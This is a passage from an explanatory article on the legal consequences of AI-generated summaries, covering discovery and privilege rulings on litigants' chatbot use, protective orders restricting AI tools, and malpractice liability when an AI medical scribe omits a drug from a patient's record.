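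An opponent has a strong argument for substantial need if the source no longer exists. For example, if a witness has died and nobody kept the audio of the interview, a summary may be the best remaining account of what the witness said. The judge could remove the lawyer's own comments before the summary is handed over. A party that deletes recordings to limit its exposure may therefore make its summaries easier to obtain.

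Lawyers also waive the protection by filing the summary, and they risk waiving it by showing the summary to a witness before the witness testifies. If they give it to a testifying expert, the other side can usually obtain the facts in it that the expert considered.

### Summaries that litigants make for themselves

On February 10, 2026, two federal judges ruled on litigants who had used chatbots without a lawyer's involvement, and the litigants fared very differently.

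Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors, had used Anthropic's Claude to prepare about 31 documents on his possible defence. His lawyers had not asked him to. FBI agents seized the documents when they searched his home. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) held that prosecutors could read them.

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. Heppner's exchanges with Claude did not qualify, because Claude is not a lawyer and its privacy policy allowed Anthropic to train on users' conversations and disclose them to others. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. The work product claim failed because the documents were not prepared by or for his lawyers and did not reflect their strategy. Judge Rakoff wrote that if the lawyers had directed Heppner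 to use Claude, it might arguably have functioned like a professional working as their agent.

In a footnote, the court said that even if some of the information Heppner typed in was privileged, he waived the privilege by sharing it. A client who pastes a lawyer's letter into a public chatbot for a summary could lose the privilege in the same way.

In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan employment case, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused the defendants' demand for everything concerning the self-represented plaintiff's use of AI in the lawsuit. Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes on Whether AI-Generated Materials Warrant Work-Product Protection* quotes his reasoning that AI programs "are tools, not persons". Privilege can be lost by telling almost any outsider, but a party waives work-product protection only by disclosing the material to an adversary or in a way likely to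 reach one, as McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* explains. Patti also found the request late, irrelevant and disproportionate, according to The Employer Handbook's *The Civil Case That Brings Some Sanity to the AI Privilege Debate*.

Arnold & Porter considers the two rulings consistent because Warner was acting as her own advocate and Heppner had lawyers. This slightly oversimplifies the law, since the civil rule protects documents prepared "by or for" a party, whether or not a lawyer was involved. Rakoff was deciding a criminal case, but he expressly disagreed with an earlier civil ruling that had protected a plaintiff's own preparation without proof that a lawyer directed it. The difference matters for someone like the injured worker, who has a lawyer but might put his own deposition into ChatGPT the night before meeting her. The wording of the civil rule should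 protect him, but a judge who followed Rakoff could decide otherwise.

State courts have since leaned towards protecting AI prompts and outputs. Fischer (2026), in *Assini v Hayward*, quashed a subpoena to OpenAI for a self-represented New York defendant's prompts, uploads and outputs. A day earlier, a Texas business court had protected the ChatGPT conversations of a company principal who was not representing himself. Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026) notes that the plaintiff in the Texas case, *Tate Group*, still had to disclose which discovery materials and work product it had shared with ChatGPT. An opponent may therefore learn which transcripts a party gave the software without seeing the resulting summary.

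### An expert's missing prompts

Experts who testify get much less privacy. In a pollution suit against Shell companies in Connecticut, the Conservation Law Foundation's expert, the historian Naomi Oreskes, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out relevant documents from a large collection. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the foundation to disclose her prompts because they were part of her method.

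The foundation objected that the order would force it to hand over material that did not exist, according to E&E News' *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI*. In November, District Judge Vernon Oliver upheld the order and gave the foundation until December 18 to comply. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that nobody had kept a complete record of the prompts. It also reports that Oliver gave a second ground for the order, that prompts determining which documents an expert reads are part of "the basis" for her opinions, which her report has to disclose anyway.

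The second ground could be riskier for parties who keep poor records. When an expert's report omits a required disclosure, federal rules generally bar the party from using the information or the witness unless the failure was justified or harmless. This bar does not require proof of intent, as the severe measures under Rule 37(e) do. An engineer who had AI choose which parts of sixty depositions to read would be wise to save the prompts, because even a careful reading of the chosen pages would not show what the software had left out.

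### Orders that limit uploading

A protective order restricts what the parties may do with material they receive from each other, which often includes deposition transcripts. Judges have begun to add limits on AI use to these orders, and the limits differ considerably. Kirkland & Ellis (2026) quotes a ban on uploading confidential documents in *Warner*, which the court imposed four months before it protected the plaintiff's own AI materials. *Important A.I. Work Product and Protective Order Decision* (Berman, 2026) reproduces a more permissive clause from *Morgan v. V2X*, a Colorado employment case. Two more examples come from Kansas.

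| Case | Material covered | AI use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| *Warner v. Gilbarco* | Documents marked confidential | None |
| *Morgan v. V2X* | Confidential information | Only if the provider's contract bars training on it, limits disclosure and allows deletion |
| *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals* | All discovery material | No consumer tools |
| *Airbnb v. Tillman* | Confidential information | Only after the user certifies deletion, restricted access and security in writing |

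Under the *Morgan* order, a party must also keep written proof of the provider's promises. The judge acknowledged that the clause would rule out most free and cheap tools, putting people without lawyers at a disadvantage. A self-represented litigant would have to read a confidential 300-page transcript that a firm with a business account could have summarised in minutes. The judge thought the risk to confidentiality justified this difference. The judge also required the plaintiff to name the tool he had used, so that the company could find out where its information had gone.

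The *Airbnb* ruling of December 2, 2026, concerns software that can open files on the user's own computer. Alan Tillman, who is defending a trademark suit without a lawyer, kept Airbnb's confidential files on his hard drive and gave OpenAI's Codex access to the folder. He argued that "Nothing has been uploaded". *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland rejected this argument because giving the program access amounted to submitting the files to it. Wieland barred Tillman from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and ordered him to pay the company's expenses for the sanctions motion. She did not ban AI from the rest of the case or strike the filings he had drafted with it.

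Tillman also conceded that he could not certify what happened in the provider's own retention and backup systems, and few users could. In 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because news publishers wanted them for their copyright suits. A lawyer who promises to delete a confidential transcript from an AI tool is therefore relying partly on the provider, and possibly on another court, to allow the deletion.

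### Meetings with an AI notetaker

An AI notetaker joins a video call, transcribes it and usually circulates a summary. Before such tools, many meetings produced little more than a few handwritten notes. Foley & Lardner warns that transcription tools can preserve side comments and half-finished thoughts and distort the record of board deliberations and internal investigations.

An opponent can generally obtain the summary of an ordinary business meeting if it is relevant. The summary is not work product because nobody prepared it for litigation, and inviting a lawyer to the call does not make the whole discussion privileged. If the factory's managers discussed a faulty valve a month before the accident, the worker's lawyer could ask for the summary, the transcript and any surviving audio. An exaggeration in the AI-generated summary would not entitle the factory to withhold these records.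 The factory would have to explain the exaggeration, which is easier if it kept the audio.

A call in which the managers ask their lawyer for legal advice differs from Heppner's case because the people talking are a client and a lawyer. Confidentiality is the weak point, because if the vendor may train on recordings or pass them to others, an opponent could use Rakoff's argument about Claude's privacy policy. A contract that forbids both would make that argument much harder. Checking who receives the summary would also help protect confidentiality, since the invitation list may include an outside consultant who left before the legal discussion began.

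Under Rule 26(b)(3)(C), any person can obtain their own earlier statement about the case without showing substantial need. The rule covers statements that the person signed or approved, and recordings or transcripts that are "substantially verbatim". It would not normally cover a lawyer's handwritten notes of an interview with the valve technician, or a short AI summary that the technician never approved. It would cover the AI notetaker's audio and full transcript, and the technician could then give her copy to the other side.

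## Who answers when a wrong summary has been relied on

Rules on evidence and sanctions do little for someone injured by a wrong summary, who normally has to sue for negligence to get compensation. Lawyers call negligence malpractice when a professional is at fault. Unutzer lists four things a patient typically has to prove: the doctor owed a duty of care, the doctor breached it, the breach caused an injury, and the injury did harm that the law compensates.

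No court appears to have ruled on a malpractice claim over an AI scribe's error. Healthcare Dive reported in September 2026 that there were no public cases, though one interviewee, who is both a doctor and a lawyer, said "that doesn't mean there are zero". Many malpractice claims settle privately, and doctors adopted scribes widely only in 2025 and 2026, so the first rulings may not come soon. *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, a study of online discussions, found no independently verified harm to patients in its data, but online posts are a poor source of evidence about such harm.

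### One missing drug

Suppose a patient tells her family doctor that a hospital in another state has put her on warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. The AI scribe omits the drug and the doctor signs the note. A week later the hospital's discharge letter arrives, and a clerk scans it into the chart. The next month the patient goes to an urgent care clinic with an infection. The doctor there reads only an AI summary of her chart. The summary mentions neither the warfarin nor the letter, and the doctor prescribes an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect. The patient has a brain bleed that leaves lasting damage.

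The family doctor clearly has a duty to keep competent records. According to Unutzer, American courts have held that doctors owe this duty and that a documentation failure can be the legal cause of an injury such as unnecessary surgery. The patient's hardest task may be proving that she mentioned warfarin, because the note doesn't include it, the doctor probably doesn't remember, and the clinic may have deleted the audio. A log showing that the doctor signed within seconds would help her, as would evidence of what careful doctors do. According to Henry, the physician's edits in the Washington State dispute over a telehealth recording included adding details that the software may have omitted.

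The family doctor could reply that the urgent care doctor should have asked about medicines, or that the patient should have mentioned the warfarin again. Neither argument is likely to defeat the claim entirely, because the family doctor could foresee that other doctors would rely on the chart. In most states, though, a jury could divide the blame and reduce the award by the patient's share.

Another defence could become stronger if most competent doctors come to skim AI drafts. Malpractice law usually compares a doctor with other competent doctors, so a defendant could then argue that skimming is accepted practice. Courts can reject a common practice as careless, but they rarely do. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court rejected eye specialists' practice of not routinely testing younger patients for glaucoma.

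The urgent care doctor also owed the patient a duty, and reading only a summary before prescribing looks careless. But opening the family doctor's note would not have helped, because it omitted warfarin too. The patient would have to show that a competent doctor would have found the discharge letter, or would have asked what medicines she was taking. The second argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on how much of a long chart an urgent care doctor should read.

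She sues both doctors, and her lawyer hires a medical expert. The expert works from an AI digest of the same chart and advises that the chart doesn't mention warfarin. She accepts a small settlement.

The expert and the lawyer both failed her, but claims against experts are difficult. American law generally protects witnesses from being sued over their testimony, and states differ on whether an expert's own client can sue over careless advice. English law has allowed clients to do so since the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Jones v Kaney* (2011). A malpractice claim against the lawyer is simpler, but the patient would have to prove that the discharge letter would have won her more money, which means proving much of her original case. If the doctors' expert had made the same mistake, she would ordinarily have no claim against that expert. Her lawyer would have to produce the letter and challenge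 the opinion in court.

### Why the signer answers

According to *Your AI scribe is saving you time* (Shryock, 2026), the physician who signs an AI-generated note, rather than the vendor, is liable for it in nearly every scenario. Shryock reports that legal commentators apply the "captain of the ship" doctrine, which makes the directing physician responsible for errors he or she could have caught. That doctrine developed around surgeons and operating-room staff, and many American courts have narrowed or abandoned it. The physician who signs the note would be liable even without the doctrine, because physicians have their own duty to keep competent records.

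Holding the signer responsible has practical advantages. The patient knows whom to sue, even if the vendor has gone out of business, and doesn't have to find out why the software dropped a drug. The family doctor heard the conversation, so she is well placed to notice what is missing. The threat of a lawsuit gives her a reason to look. Sarah Matt, a physician whom Shryock quotes, says of clinicians who use AI notes that "they still signed it, and so it's still their responsibility".

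Liability may be a weaker incentive to check notes than it seems. Unutzer thinks the overall risk of liability is low, because a claim requires a significant error that the doctor misses, a note that falls below the standard of care, and resulting harm. Skimming, by contrast, saves time every day. Shryock cites a study of 8,581 clinicians in which those who adopted scribes saved about 16 minutes of documentation time per eight scheduled hours with patients. If a doctor sees 20 patients in that time, the saving is 48 seconds per patient, and an extra minute of checking per note would more than cancel it.

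Physicians also miss errors when they review notes. In an evaluation that Shryock cites, 18% of physician-reviewed notes had omissions, 11.5% had fabrications, and 5.3%, or about one in 19, had a significant error. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would sign about one note with a significant error daily, though few of these notes would lead to an injury.

### The "liability sink" objection

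Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, compare the clinician to a heat sink, which draws heat away from a machine. In their example, a system recommends insulin for a diabetic patient but is less accurate for some ethnic groups. The clinician, who had no part in designing the system and doesn't know about this weakness, takes the blame if the advice is wrong. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, also consider it increasingly inappropriate to hold physicians solely liable when they use decision-support systems.

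Attention is also limited. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told Medical Economics that after 49 perfect notes he would not be fully attentive to the fiftieth. His institution has no technical way to confirm that a physician has read a note before signing it. Matt points out that many clinicians had no say in whether their workplace adopted a scribe.

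The objection is weaker for a scribe than for the insulin system. The family doctor doesn't need to understand a language model to notice that warfarin is missing from the summary of a conversation she has just had. The objection is stronger for the urgent care doctor, who wasn't there and had no sign that the summary had a gap. *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms*, a 2023 review, describes a proposal to hold makers liable for autonomous tools and clinicians liable for assistive ones, on the basis that clinicians can evaluate an assistive tool's output independently. The urgent care doctor could have evaluated the summary by opening the chart, which is the work it was supposed to save him, but he could also have asked the patient.

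Defenders of the present rule can also point out that an insurer or employer usually pays. Lawton and colleagues answer that the law still has to find the clinician at fault, and that being involved in a patient's injury can cause the clinician serious mental illness. In the United States, insurers must also report malpractice payments made on a named doctor's behalf to a national database that hospitals consult. These are good reasons to spread the blame more fairly, but the patient still needs someone to pay for her care.

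### Employers and hospitals

An employer is vicariously liable for an employee's negligence at work, so the patient could recover from the family doctor's clinic without showing that the clinic itself did anything wrong. She would still have to prove that the doctor was negligent. Many American hospital doctors are contractors, but a hospital may be liable for them if it presented them as its own staff.

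A hospital can also be negligent in how it introduces a tool, for example by skipping a pilot, ignoring complaints that the scribe leaves out medicines, or scheduling appointments so tightly that nobody has time to read the drafts. The FDA will not usually have vetted the tool, because ordinary scribes fall outside device regulation, as *Liability Risks of Ambient Clinical Workflows With Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes.

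Experts interviewed by Healthcare Dive recommended a pilot, continuing audits, and prompts to confirm medicines, doses and allergies. In August 2026, the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company published its *AI Scribe Risk Mitigation Checklist for Practices and Clinicians*, which separates the organisation's responsibilities from the practitioner's. Neither list is binding, but a patient's lawyer could use either to argue that a careful hospital would have done more.

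Causation is difficult to prove because the patient would have to show that an audit would have exposed the problem and that the hospital would have fixed it before her visit. Lawton and colleagues observe that a claim against the clinician requires less evidence. Lawyers therefore have good reason to focus on the clinician even if the hospital's choices contributed more to the error.

### Vendors and their contracts

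In a product liability claim, the patient would have to prove that the scribe was defective, and one bad note doesn't prove that. In many states, proving a design defect requires evidence of a practical, safer alternative, such as a screen where the doctor must confirm every medicine mentioned. She would probably need the vendor's test data and an expert to interpret it.

American courts also disagree about whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed, but only for defects in the app, not for ideas or expression within it. A missing word in a medical note could arguably count as either a defect or expression.

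The closest ruling may be the Supreme Court of Alabama's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023). Joshua Sampson visited a clinic that used software to class heart-screening results as "normal" or "abnormal". After he died, his estate sued the software company, clinic businesses and two doctors. According to testimony reproduced by FindLaw, no independent doctor evaluated the data before the report went back to the clinic, and the company did not exercise "any sort of clinical judgment" for the clinic's patients. According to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026), the developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

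A scribe vendor could make the same argument, because its product also leaves the final text to a doctor. But a vendor that knows many doctors skim drafts can foresee that some omissions will go uncorrected. The patient also never agreed to the vendor's contract with the clinic. That contract may help show what the vendor undertook to do, but a clause capping the vendor's liability to the clinic should not by itself cap its liability to the patient.

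Shryock reports that vendor contracts typically limit the vendor's liability for documentation errors. Some contracts also have indemnification clauses, which make one party cover the other's losses, so a clinic could have to pay for a successful claim against its vendor. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* warns organisations to take account of these clauses but gives no specific advice, because the contracts are confidential. ProAssurance, a malpractice insurer, tells practices to seek remedies for "misinformation or system errors". A large hospital may be able to get them, but a practice with two doctors probably has to accept the vendor's standard terms.

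In England and Wales the patient would find it harder to claim against the vendor because, as Lawton and colleagues explain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 appears not to cover software supplied without hardware. A doctor who pays compensation can ask the developer to contribute, but must show that the developer is liable too, and the contract may exclude the claim. The European Union's new product liability directive expressly covers software, for products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, but it doesn't apply in England and Wales.

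Whether any of these claims is worth bringing may depend on insurance. In Medical Economics' *AI on Trial* (2025), the chief operating officer of The Doctors Company said that the insurer had no AI exclusion in October 2025 and would "defend and potentially indemnify" a physician if AI played a role in a claim. She added that some other insurers were introducing policy riders or specialised AI cover. Vendors may be less well insured. The law firm Fenwick reports that insurers were adding AI exclusions to cyber and technology policies ahead of 2026 renewals, so a small vendor that lost a case might be unable to pay.

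### Correcting a record after others have copied it

Even if the patient is compensated, her chart will still omit warfarin until someone corrects it. The family doctor can add it in an addendum, or the patient can request an amendment under HIPAA. The clinic has 60 days to act on her request, with one possible 30-day extension. If it agrees, it must make reasonable efforts to notify anyone she names, and anyone it knows has the uncorrected information and might rely on it to her detriment. A healthcare provider that receives this notice must amend its own records.

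That duty to pursue copies is unusually strong, but it may not reach all of them. The family doctor's clinic may not know that the urgent care clinic generated a summary. HIPAA generally doesn't bind a malpractice insurer or an opposing expert, and each may keep a digest that omits the drug. Because an amendment usually leaves the old note in place with a correction attached, the next AI summary could also draw on the uncorrected text.

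Data-protection law in the UK and the EU gives people a more direct right. An AI summary about a person is personal data, so that person can ask whoever holds it to correct or complete it, and should normally get a response within a month. The holder must also tell everyone it sent the summary to about any correction, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. An asylum seeker could use this right if a summary of her interview mentioned only one of her two detentions. But she has to know the summary exists, and the Home Office reportedly doesn't tell applicants about these summaries.

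A witness may have 30 days to submit changes to a deposition transcript, but a law firm can run the transcript through AI on the day it arrives. A summary made that early will not include the changes unless somebody updates it. If the court reporter made a transcription error, Rule 32(d)(4) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a party to object promptly once it knows of the error or could have found it with reasonable diligence. A lawyer who read only the summary may lose the right to object before noticing the error.

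Rule 10(e) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure lets courts correct omissions and misstatements made in the record by error or accident. The rule doesn't help if the transcript is right and the trial judge relied on a wrong summary of it. The losing party then has to argue on appeal that the judge's finding was clearly erroneous.

The parties also generally cannot use Rule 10(e) to add evidence the trial judge never had. Suppose that in the valve case both sides worked from summaries and nobody filed page 240, where the technician recognised her signature on the maintenance log. The appeal judges would usually refuse to consider that page, even though it would show the ruling was wrong.

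### Proposals for sharing responsibility

Several proposed remedies would make errors easier to catch, or would spread the cost of errors that are missed. Some would have helped the patient on warfarin much more than others.

| Proposal | Likely effect in the warfarin case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Link each statement to its source | Little, because the note had no statement about warfarin | Does not reveal omissions |
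| Ask the doctor to confirm medicines before signing | Might have reminded her of the warfarin | Doctors may click through |
| Log the doctor's review | Better evidence of whether she read the note | Time on screen does not prove attention |
| Test scribes independently | Advance warning if this one often dropped medicines | Updates can make the results out of date |
| Share liability | More than one party able to pay | Each may leave the checking to the others |

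Review logs would be more useful if products recorded reviews in the same way. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* reports that no established standards exist for audit trails of how clinical notes are generated. A record of the doctor's edits would show more than a one-click "note reviewed" statement, but it would also give the patient's lawyer a list of drafts the doctor left unchanged.

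Independent testing would address the complaint that clinicians can't see how a tool fails. Topaz and colleagues recommend independent validation studies and open audits of error rates. If tests showed that a scribe often missed newly mentioned medicines, doctors would know to check that part of the note first. It would then be fairer to blame a doctor who skipped that check, and easier to hold a vendor or hospital responsible for ignoring the results.

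In November 2026 the AMA called for laws to protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants vendors to carry adequate insurance and disclose performance data, and wants organisations that require a particular product to answer for its harmful errors. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes an AMA brief that gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the brief also targets indemnification clauses in vendor contracts.

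Using a scribe "as intended" would include reviewing the draft. The proposed protection could therefore cover a family doctor who read the note carefully and still missed the warfarin, but it should not cover one who signed the note unread. If legislators protected both, doctors would have no legal reason to check the notes. Holding hospitals responsible for tools they impose seems easier to justify, since they choose the product and control how much time doctors have for review.

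Lawton and colleagues describe a proposal to pool the risk by covering clinicians and developers under a joint insurance scheme. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* favours shared strict liability, under which a patient would not have to prove that anyone was careless. Either approach could spare the patient on warfarin years of argument over who lost track of the drug. However, a doctor or vendor who pays the same whatever the error rate has less reason to reduce it. Premiums could rise with a product's measured error rate, but setting them would require independent tests that few scribes have had.
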